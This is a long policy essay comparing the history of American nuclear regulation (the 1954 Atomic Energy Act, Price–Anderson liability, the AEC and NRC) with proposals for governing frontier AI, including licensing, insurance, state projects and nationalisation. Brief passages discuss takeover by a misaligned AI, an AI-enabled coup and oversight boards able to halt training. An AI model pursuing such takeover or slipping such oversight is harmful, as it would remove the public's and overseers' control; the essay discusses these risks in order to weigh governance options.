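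Fearon's argument depends largely on whether AI could help one side find the other's submarines, disable its missiles or shoot them down, and nobody can be sure that it never will. But the argument matters for negotiations even if it is only probably right. A government that trusts its nuclear deterrent can tolerate being second in AI for a while, so it has less to fear from a limit on AI. It would still want AI for the economic gains, which a nuclear deterrent does not restrict.

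## Opening atomic energy to private companies: licences, liability and a regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred American companies from building nuclear power stations or owning the fuel to run them. Congress lifted the first restriction with a new Act in August 1954 and the second ten years later. The country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, traces the 1954 Act mainly to a fear of falling behind other countries. Britain was making progress with power reactors, and the Soviet Union connected a small one to its grid two months before Eisenhower signed the Act. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had spoken in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift towards Moscow if the Soviet Union won.

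Officials also wanted to show that atomic energy had good uses. In December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen device, Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations. He proposed an international agency to share fissile material for civilian use, an idea that led to the IAEA. Companies complained to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that they could not develop reactors while the 1946 Act kept the technical information secret.

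### Private reactors, borrowed fuel

The 1954 Act let companies own reactors under licence from the AEC. The AEC kept the weapons programme and ownership of the fuel, which it lent to the companies until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

A company needed one approval to build a plant and another to load fuel. It could get a construction permit with an unfinished design, provided there was enough detail to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the chosen site without undue risk. After construction, the AEC checked that the plant met the safety requirements before the company could load fuel. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each application, and the commissioners decided. They judged each reactor separately because nobody yet knew enough to write general standards.

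Approval in two stages let companies start building while engineers were still working on the safety questions. This saved time, but a company had already spent most of its money by the time it came up for the second approval, and a refusal would have wasted it.

Few companies were eager, since they expected no quick profits. In January 1955 the AEC offered them free research, subsidies and seven years' free use of fuel, and by August five companies or groups had announced plans. Democrats on the Joint Committee thought progress was too slow. In 1956 their bill to make the AEC itself build six reactors narrowly failed. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, believed in private industry and needed its reactors to succeed, but his agency also had to decide whether they were safe.

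The first application under this programme came in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The outside experts reported that too little was known to be sure it could run there without danger to the public. In June, while the AEC was still reviewing the application, Strauss told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report, and in August it granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily have granted the permit, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

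In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the accident does not prove the experts' particular doubts were right. But the commissioners had approved the plant hoping that somebody would resolve those doubts later.

### The Price–Anderson Act

Utilities and manufacturers were also afraid of being sued. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, more than they offered any other industry, but a serious accident could cost far more. A General Electric executive told the Joint Committee in 1957 that the company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless Congress acted.

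The Price–Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of federal cover for each accident to the $60 million available from private insurers, and capped total liability at $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, because he did not want to write the industry a "blank check". In March 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated for the AEC that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage, of which $560 million would have covered 8 percent.

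The Act benefited the industry most, but it also benefited people living near reactors. Without it, they could have sued a utility for any amount, but a bankrupt utility would have paid only what it had. The Act gave them a larger and more certain fund for most accidents, but they gave up the right to sue anyone for more. Congress could vote extra money after a disaster but did not have to.

The liability cap probably did little to make utilities careless. A utility with $200 million of assets could not lose more than that, whether its liability was capped at $560 million or unlimited. The insurance mattered more because it protected those assets. The cap made more difference to manufacturers such as General Electric, which the Act also covered and which could have paid larger claims.

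Owners still had a strong reason to avoid accidents, because they stood to lose the reactor. In March 1979 the core of a new reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the cleanup cost about $1 billion. AI companies have less to lose in this way, because a disaster caused by a model would leave its weights and the data centre intact. Liability would therefore have to provide more of the incentive to prevent one.

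The Act also improved safety procedures. Anderson attached amendments that gave the outside experts a permanent legal role, made their reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed all three but accepted them to get the insurance.

### Emergency cooling and the end of the AEC

The industry grew slowly until 1963, when General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete plant for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money on the deal but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies won orders, though they lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

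| Year | Nuclear plants ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

The new plants were also much bigger. By the late 1960s manufacturers were designing reactors of 1,000 megawatts, though nobody had run one larger than about 200. The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970 while its caseload grew sevenfold, so each person had more than four and a half times as many cases. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

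Larger reactors created a new danger. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. In small reactors, the AEC had relied on the containment building, the shell around the reactor, to hold in any radioactive material. In 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a molten core in a large reactor might break through that building, which meant that public safety now depended on the emergency cooling.

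There was little experimental evidence that emergency cooling would work, and the AEC had diverted money from safety research to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a simulated core nine inches long, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept about 90 percent of the coolant from reaching the core, and it ran out through the break instead. A real core is 144 inches long, and the model differed from a power reactor in other ways, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail, but they did show that the AEC's methods of predicting an accident had missed something.

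The AEC tried to keep the test results quiet, even from the Joint Committee, while it wrote interim rules, but the news came out. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the rules vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. Public hearings began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rules made only small, though important, changes to the interim ones. The AEC could probably have arrived at much the same rules with far less damage by publishing the test results at once.

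In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, told nuclear companies not to expect the commission to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles". He wanted it to act as a referee, but its critics still compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse.

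Congress split the agency in 1974, partly to satisfy those critics but also because President Nixon had asked during the oil crisis for a separate body that could concentrate on licensing reactors, and presumably license them faster.

### Did the NRC stifle nuclear power?

Many supporters of nuclear power think the separate regulator became too strict. An agency that takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for electricity has a reason to keep asking for more safeguards. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to half-built plants, and every month of delay added interest to the companies' debts.

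But the industry's decline began too early for the NRC to have caused it. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, the NRC's first year. Demand for electricity, which had been doubling roughly every decade, grew much more slowly after the oil crisis, just as borrowing became more expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Manufacturers contributed to the decline by selling large plants before anyone had experience of running them, and stricter rules under the AEC may have contributed too.

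Recent projects also point to other causes. In 2012, after about four years of review, the NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners then took more than a decade to finish them, at over twice the expected cost, and Westinghouse, which had designed them, went bankrupt during construction. A faster licence would have saved only a small part of the total time.

The government is nevertheless speeding up the NRC. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, about as long as a construction permit alone took in 1970. In November 2026 the House passed six more bills, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. Two would loosen the reforms Anderson won in 1957. One would end compulsory hearings on uncontested applications, although people whose interests are affected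 could still request a hearing. The other would let the outside experts decline to review matters they think do not merit their attention.

These two changes look reasonable for familiar designs. The outside experts were most useful in 1956, when the design was new and the commissioners were in a hurry, so the second change is safe only if the experts themselves decide what to skip.

### The 1954 Act as a model for AI

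In The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic recommend the 1954 framework as an example for AI. They argue that a country facing a great-power rival needs clear, central rules that encourage companies to develop a disruptive technology. In their view, the Act let the United States safely lead in civilian and military nuclear technology.

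Those who praise the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as a single regulator are right that companies benefited from having one set of federal rules. But Congress broke up the AEC after twenty years because the public no longer trusted it. Competition with a rival, Murray's "nuclear power race", was part of the problem. It was one reason the AEC was so anxious to see private reactors built, and that pressure helped a doubtful one win approval.

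Other writers take the NRC as their model, which had no duty to promote the industry. Hatz finds that several of them want one external body with a clear mandate to audit AI developers. According to Hatz, Wasil and colleagues would borrow the rule that a company must show in advance that its risks are below a set limit. The government could then act without first proving that a model was dangerous. The rule would be hard to apply to AI because no developer has figures for model misbehaviour comparable to a reactor owner's estimates of how often a pump is likely to fail.

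The two-step licence raises the question of whether an AI regulator should approve a model before training, before release, or both. Approval only before release would repeat the weakness of the AEC's second step, since the developer would already have spent the money. It would also miss accidents inside the company, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July. Approval before training would come early enough, but the regulator would have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

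### Trout's plan for liability and insurance

Price–Anderson has inspired a proposal of its own. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The liability would have three features:

- It would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
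- It would be exclusive, so nobody else would have to pay.
- It would have a cap, and developers would have to carry insurance.

Trout argues that insurance should be compulsory because a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a huge lawsuit does not fully deter it. The companies that push furthest ahead are also likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium turns a distant, uncertain cost into a definite one that they must pay now.

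Insurers would also have a reason to investigate. Nuclear insurers pool their money and send engineers to inspect reactors, and because they do not compete for this business, they can share what they learn. After Three Mile Island, reactor owners set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout cites a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings, and the institute helped to force out its top executives by taking those warnings to the company's board and the NRC. The case is a good argument for inspection by an industry's own members, but the institute had a regulator to turn to.

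To avoid encouraging recklessness, Trout proposes setting the liability cap well above what a developer could pay, and doubts that a cap much above $200 billion, for example, would make anyone more careful. That works for a company worth less than the cap. But Alphabet, Google's parent, is worth well over $1 trillion, so a $200 billion cap would protect its shareholders at the victims' expense.

The nuclear record is also less reassuring than it looks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers have profited from insuring reactors and price each site carefully, but that policy limits shield them from catastrophic losses. An insurer that pays at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. No American reactor accident has come close to reaching the cap.

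Insurance makes least sense for the worst cases. After a takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, there might be no court left to award damages. This limits the comparison that *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws between such a takeover and a reactor meltdown. Trout accepts that some risks are uninsurable and does not offer insurance as a substitute for regulation. A separate paper by Trout, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes the government as insurer of last resort for those risks.

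Under a 1975 change to Price–Anderson, if an accident costs more than the reactor owner's insurance covers, the owners of all the other large reactors must contribute. This brings the total available to more than $16 billion and gives each owner a financial interest in the others' safety. A similar rule might suit AI better than a federal guarantee. It would give frontier developers a reason to report a careless rival, though they would have to share more information than they do now.

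### The White House accord and the alternatives

For now, American developers work under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. It calls for internal controls, a team inside each company to oversee them, supervision by the board, and outside audits (Steinbock, 2026, *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*). Its only hint of firmer rules is that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump said about ten people would watch over the accord.

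Steinbock objects that nobody can enforce the accord, but it may still be useful. If the companies keep proper records for their auditors, a later regulator will be able to inspect those records. The AEC, by contrast, had to write its first reactor rules with very little operating experience.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026, no named author) proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards while models were in development. Companies supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could face penalties if they knowingly hid serious risks.

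The examiners are the best part of the plan, because they could see problems before release. The NRC similarly stations inspectors at power plants. But the framework leaves open whether examiners could halt a training run or a release. Six months is very little time to develop a hazard scale. The AEC judged reactors case by case because it could not yet write general standards, and a rushed scale could give a dangerous model a low hazard rating.

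Congress has stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to nuclear licensing because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

None of the three would override stricter state laws, although a Senate draft in September would have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Dropping that provision protects the states, but Congress also gives up something it could trade. Anderson got his safety reforms past the AEC because they came with the insurance the industry wanted. A single national rule is probably the closest equivalent Congress could offer AI companies, and it would be worth offering only in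 return for strong federal powers.

### Who promotes AI and also polices it

A regulator inside the Commerce Department, which already runs the testing centre CAISI, would have a conflict of interest. The department promotes exports of American AI while also deciding which chips companies may sell abroad. The regulator would answer to a secretary whose job is to help American business, much as the AEC's safety staff answered to commissioners who wanted reactors built. The White House has the same conflict, because it oversees the accord while urging the companies to stay ahead of China.

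Britain has a different problem. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says British law lacks, among other things, a right of access to models and the power to stop a dangerous one. The committee argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Schlesinger made a similar point to the nuclear industry in 1971, when the AEC had already lost much of the public's confidence.

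Congress could avoid the conflict by making the AI regulator independent of the Commerce Department from the start. The Joint Committee's staff considered a separate nuclear regulator after the Detroit dispute and advised against it, mainly because too few qualified people were available to staff one. AI experts are also scarce, and they can earn far more at the companies they would regulate. One of the House's November bills would let the NRC pay its senior career staff 10 percent above the usual ceiling. An AI regulator would probably need to offer much more than that.

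## State project, partnership or private laboratories for AI

Licensing assumes that private companies will build AI. In 1942 there was little question of a private company building an atomic bomb, because none tried and probably none could have. The bomb programme belonged to the government, so in 1946 Congress only had to decide which part of the government should keep it. Today private companies own the most capable AI models and employ most of the people who know how to make them, so a government that wants more control has to take it from those companies.

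### The case for a state-led project

In 2024 the US–China commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AI, but the measures it proposed would not make the government the owner of a model. According to MeriTalk, the commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX rating", the highest priority for supplies. Groves also used contracts and priority ratings, but under his contracts the government owned the plants and the product.

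Leopold Aschenbrenner made a fuller case the same year in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His case is mainly a forecast: he expects that by 2027 or 2028 officials will see that superintelligence is near and put it under some form of government control. He thinks outright nationalisation is possible but unlikely. The leading developers would "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

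Aschenbrenner thinks only the state could keep Chinese spies from stealing the model weights. He also doubts that competing companies would slow down if the safety evidence looked bad. Above all, he wants an elected government to control a weapon this powerful, because "you can't have random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". He notes that private companies make parts for American nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. He is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks leaving AI to private companies looks worse.

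He expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to help change minds in Washington. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was at least a mild version of this, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. This is some evidence against his forecast, though his deadline is still more than a year away.

Somebody would also have to make such a project safe. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works out how, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. A single project could set one list of dangerous abilities that would halt its work, and no domestic rival could gain by using a looser list. Competing companies find this hard. Anthropic's policy at the time let it relax its own safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. The proposed safeguards include these:

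- Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, but extending the pause would take increasingly senior approval.
- The technical teams would have to convince a civilian board that each major step was safe. These steps include starting to train a model, using it inside the project and giving it access to new systems.
- A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each step, so that the people managing the risk did not also measure it.

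Congress would give the board legal power to refuse, which the physicists who advised Stimson's Interim Committee never had. Even the board that now oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants can only make recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners make binding rules, the closest precedent.

The plan would be hard to sustain. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet show that a model far more capable than today's is safe, so a board that did its job would probably have to stop the project for long periods. A president who had started the project to beat China would want a board that let it continue, and Congress may no longer be able to protect the board's members from dismissal, as Sunstein acknowledges in his sketch of an AI commission.

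### Public shares, nationalisation and confiscation

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each of the largest AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would each pay a one-time tax by giving 50 percent of their stock to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth because the companies built their models on the work of millions of people without permission or payment.

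Donald Trump liked the general idea. On 5 June, he told reporters that the government might take stakes in the same companies, saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, warned against it (Ma, 2026). The Cato Institute (2026) opposes both plans. It thinks Sanders wants redistribution and control while Trump wants to make deals, and it warns that once the government owns shares, politicians will fight over who gets to use the power.

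The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but doubt his method. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier, 2026), they suggest that AI companies might accept losing the shares because the companies expect to get more back in favourable policies from a government that wants to protect its investment. A government with half of OpenAI's shares could lose money whenever its regulator delayed a model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it licensed reactors that it did not own but needed to succeed.

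They would prefer to tax the companies' energy use and have public institutions build their own models. The Berkman Klein Center's summary of the proposal (2026) calls this an "AI Public Option". The public models would compete with private ones, much as public universities compete with private universities, and the government would not have to take over any companies.

By August, Schneier and Sanders had gone further. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the two companies may never make lasting profits, because a new model loses its value within months and competitors give away models that are only slightly worse. It proposes that, if investors give up on the companies, the government turn their research into national laboratories and run their data centres like public water or electricity utilities. Executives and investors would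 get no generous payout, and researchers would have to accept civil service pay.

Taking over failed companies would be much easier than taking over successful ones, since the owners would have little left to defend. But the government would gain control only if AI disappointed investors, whereas Aschenbrenner wants government control because he expects AI to succeed beyond anything we have seen. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026), the same two writers also complain that the Trump administration has sided completely with the industry. If they are right, nationalisation under this administration would not give the public the democratic control they want.

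In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without waiting for a crash or compensating shareholders. American law makes this very difficult. The Constitution requires fair payment when the government takes private property, and the 1946 Atomic Energy Act provided compensation even for fissile material and cancelled patents. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse raises a less direct route, in which the president would use the Defense Production Act to reserve so much computing power that private companies could not train frontier models, but whether the Act allows this is disputed.

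Some socialists also oppose nationalisation. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to cheapen labour and that changing its owner would not alter this. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) accepts public ownership but argues that it does not guarantee democracy. The atomic record strongly supports this second argument. In 1949 the American government owned all the fissile material in the country, yet voters had almost no part in the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb.

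### The case for private development

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects all these plans. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls government ownership "hard" nationalisation and describes equity stakes and profit-sharing as a "soft" form of it. He argues that both let officials decide which companies deserve support and which technical ideas get developed, whereas in a market these decisions come from many companies trying different things and finding out what works. He would deal with the harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

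The history of the centrifuge is good evidence for Thierer, since the government abandoned the best way to enrich uranium and later asked companies to stop working on it. A state with a monopoly could make the same mistake in AI by backing one design and shutting down the others. But a state project can fund several methods at once, as Groves did, including some that no investor would have risked money on. Competition can fail too, as when General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors several times larger than any that utilities had yet run.

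Supporters of private development also disagree about regulation. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in the last days of July 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. A day later, Mark Zuckerberg argued that spreading powerful AI widely would itself protect people from control by a few companies and governments. A licensing agency like the NRC is compatible with Amodei's position but harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's, because a regulator cannot easily recall a model once it is widely available.

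### Apollo instead of Manhattan

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept the need for a large national programme but would model it on the Apollo moon landings. Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. The Manhattan Project and Apollo, they write, each used about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, though the Manhattan Project reached that level only in its peak year. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one weapon, whereas Apollo was public, run by civilians and produced guidance and propulsion technology with many other uses.

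Besides training models, their programme would set up local offices to help small businesses use AI, as agricultural extension offices help farmers with new methods. It would pay for work on safety and on protecting models from theft, and for research into designs that companies neglect, in case China finds a better one first. It would also build power stations and collect data on how experts solve problems. They reject the idea that artificial general intelligence is a "wonder weapon" that would bring victory just by existing, and expect the country that applies AI most widely to gain the most. They also argue that a secret race would favour China, because it would depend on building data centres and power plants, which China does quickly.

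Apollo is a less peaceful model than they suggest. Kennedy proposed the moon landing in 1961 to beat the Soviet Union, and its goal was as narrow as building the bomb. Hurry also led to the deaths of three astronauts in January 1967, when a fire broke out during a ground test in a cabin filled with pure oxygen, a danger NASA had come to accept. But the whole country knew about the fire, Congress held hearings, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft before anyone flew in it. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the laboratory's own staff decided what to change after Daghlian's death, and Slotin died nine months later doing similar work.

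Chessen and Martell also blame nuclear power's bad reputation on its association with the bomb and on fear of radiation, since by their count nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. Their explanation leaves out the AEC's attempts to hide doubts about the safety of civilian reactors. Those attempts suggest that an entirely civilian AI programme could still lose the public's trust.

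### What the Genesis Mission pays for

The Genesis Mission, the federal programme that officials most often compare with the Manhattan Project, is much closer to Apollo. Trump launched it in November 2025 under the Department of Energy, which inherited Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), the programme aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

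In practice, the Genesis Mission mostly gives research grants. It selected 297 projects in its first year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) puts the number of proposals at more than 5,000. In October it awarded $159 million to 12 of the more advanced projects, an average of about $13 million each, which are listed in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team will simulate an experimental fusion device, another will expand a database of RNA structures, and others will look for better ways to extract rare-earth metals or run particle accelerators. The department calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", but none of the listed teams is trying to build a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything.

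Genesis is also building a platform that connects government supercomputers, laboratories and data, and the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) reports more than $800 million in commitments from partners. In October the department announced another $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026). That and the 12 large awards total $255 million, about one five-hundredth of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today at the same share of GDP. Some of this may not be additional money, though Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

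The programme depends on private companies for much of its technology, including Nvidia, which supplies computing power and expertise. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Poneman pointed out that the department developed its supercomputers in six-year cycles while Nvidia and AMD planned a new AI chip every year. Groves's contractors depended on the government for uranium and plutonium, but now the government needs access to companies' machines.

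Genesis could still be a good use of public money, since companies may have little reason to pay for a database of RNA structures. But it isn't evidence that the United States has begun a state project to build superintelligence. The Manhattan Project label could be harmful anyway if Chinese officials take it literally and start such a project themselves.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

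A dispute in early 2026 tested the government's power over a private developer. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon but did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. He threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. These threats were hard to reconcile, since compelling the company implied that the military could not do without Claude, while the label implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy.

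Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon then applied the supply-chain label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while the case continued.

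An essay by the investment firm a16z imagines that in 1945 a private company called McBombalds has built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer calls the government to say that his board is not comfortable with using it on Japanese cities and that Washington can have only conditional access. Nothing like this could have happened, because DuPont and the other contractors never owned any part of the bomb.

The story is meant to sound absurd, but Franck and Szilard wanted somebody to put conditions on the bomb's use, and nobody outside the government could. Private ownership gives a company's leaders a veto that the scientists of 1945 lacked. However, voters did not choose those leaders, and the veto is weaker when other companies will supply what one company refuses to. Once OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon, Anthropic's refusal could affect the terms but could not keep advanced AI out of the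 military. The government's power as a customer and regulator was also limited. It could hurt Anthropic, but it did not get Claude on the terms it had demanded.

### How the options compare

| | State-led project | Public shares | Regulated private laboratories | Apollo-style programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Vetted staff and guarded sites | Little change | Each company protects itself | Open research, protected weights |
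| Safety under racing pressure | Ends the domestic race, not the foreign one | Race continues, and the state profits from it | Race continues unless rules bind everyone | Race continues, with more safety research |
| Concentration of power | Highest, mostly in the president's hands | State and company interests merge | Divided among a few companies | Divided more widely |
| Accountability | To the president, and to Congress if the law requires it | Through the fund's votes as a shareholder | To shareholders, courts and regulators | To Congress, in public |
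| Civilian benefits | Probably slower | Little change | Fast, where customers will pay | Fast, and aimed at public needs |

Supporters of a state project rely heavily on the security argument, but the Manhattan Project is poor evidence for it. Groves had censors and armed guards, and at least three spies at Los Alamos still passed on secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and other hackers used one of them in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. The Army did much better at guarding plutonium, and model weights resemble plutonium in that few people need to handle them. A state project could also stop selling access to its models, which would prevent foreign companies from training their own models on the answers. But the government could guard the data centres and vet the staff without owning the companies,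 if they agreed or Congress required it.

A single project would end the race between American companies, but it would not necessarily slow development. The Manhattan Project had no domestic rival, and it continued at full speed even after documents found in Strasbourg in late 1944 indicated that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Military customers may also lower safety standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that the current approach to evaluating AI models for military use is leading to a race to the bottom, and contrasts it with the risk thresholds that American nuclear researchers developed during the Cold War.

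Private ownership makes AI development harder to stop for a reason Groves never had to consider. Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping the AI boom might, and a crash would shrink the pension savings of millions of people. If the government owned shares in the AI companies, it too would have a financial reason to let them continue.

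The hardest disagreement is over power. Aschenbrenner fears that the head of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government. He points out that the state already has enough weapons to seize power, but old institutions restrain it, including courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. He contrasts these with the special governance structures of AI companies, which "collapsed the first time they were tested". He seems to mean November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and took him back within five days.

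He says in a footnote that a company head could carry out a coup without the staff's help, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. His argument has a gap, because the same could happen in the armed forces. A general can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system trained to obey the president might not, so a project that put superintelligence under the president's command could remove one of the restraints his argument relies on. The early atomic age offers little reassurance, because every use of the bomb needed people to fly the aircraft and arm the weapon. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of the safety plan, although a binding board would help if the president could not dismiss it.

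Having several competing companies gives some protection against any one of them, and against a government that wants them all to do the same thing. But competition also puts any company that stops at a disadvantage. Merging the companies would make a pause easier, but it would also make an abuse of power more dangerous. No form of ownership avoids this trade-off, so people tend to favor one project if they fear an accident most, and several if they fear tyranny most.

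The Manhattan Project's poor accountability is a warning to supporters of a state project, and Aschenbrenner treats it as one. He would involve Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later knew a great deal about the atomic programme, but its members became enthusiasts for it. Private companies have different weaknesses. Their executives answer to shareholders and can keep most of their decisions private. But people can sue them, and Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and publish his reasons, whereas publishing them might be a crime in a secret state project.

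State ownership held back some civilian uses of atomic energy. Oak Ridge began sending radioactive isotopes to hospitals for research and treatment in August 1946, but private companies had to wait years for permission to own reactors and fuel. Aschenbrenner expects private civilian uses of AI to follow once the most dangerous period has passed, and cites Boeing, which built jet bombers for the Air Force before it built the 707 airliner. But more than a billion people already use AI, whereas atomic energy had no comparable public use in 1946. A state project that diverted chips and researchers from commercial services would deprive these people of something they already have. The project could avoid much of this loss by leaving existing models on sale and keeping only the most powerful new ones for itself.

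### Gibbons and the Manhattan Project framing

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks comparing AI to the Manhattan Project is leading policymakers in the wrong direction, because the comparison implies a race to build something. Gibbons wants the government to have time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would leave it little of either.

She does find the nuclear analogy useful for showing how much responsibility can rest with one person. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. The heads of frontier developers cannot kill millions of people in half an hour, but each can release a model that might eventually harm as many if people use it to attack infrastructure or design biological weapons. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans are uncomfortable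 with that power, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make the decision.

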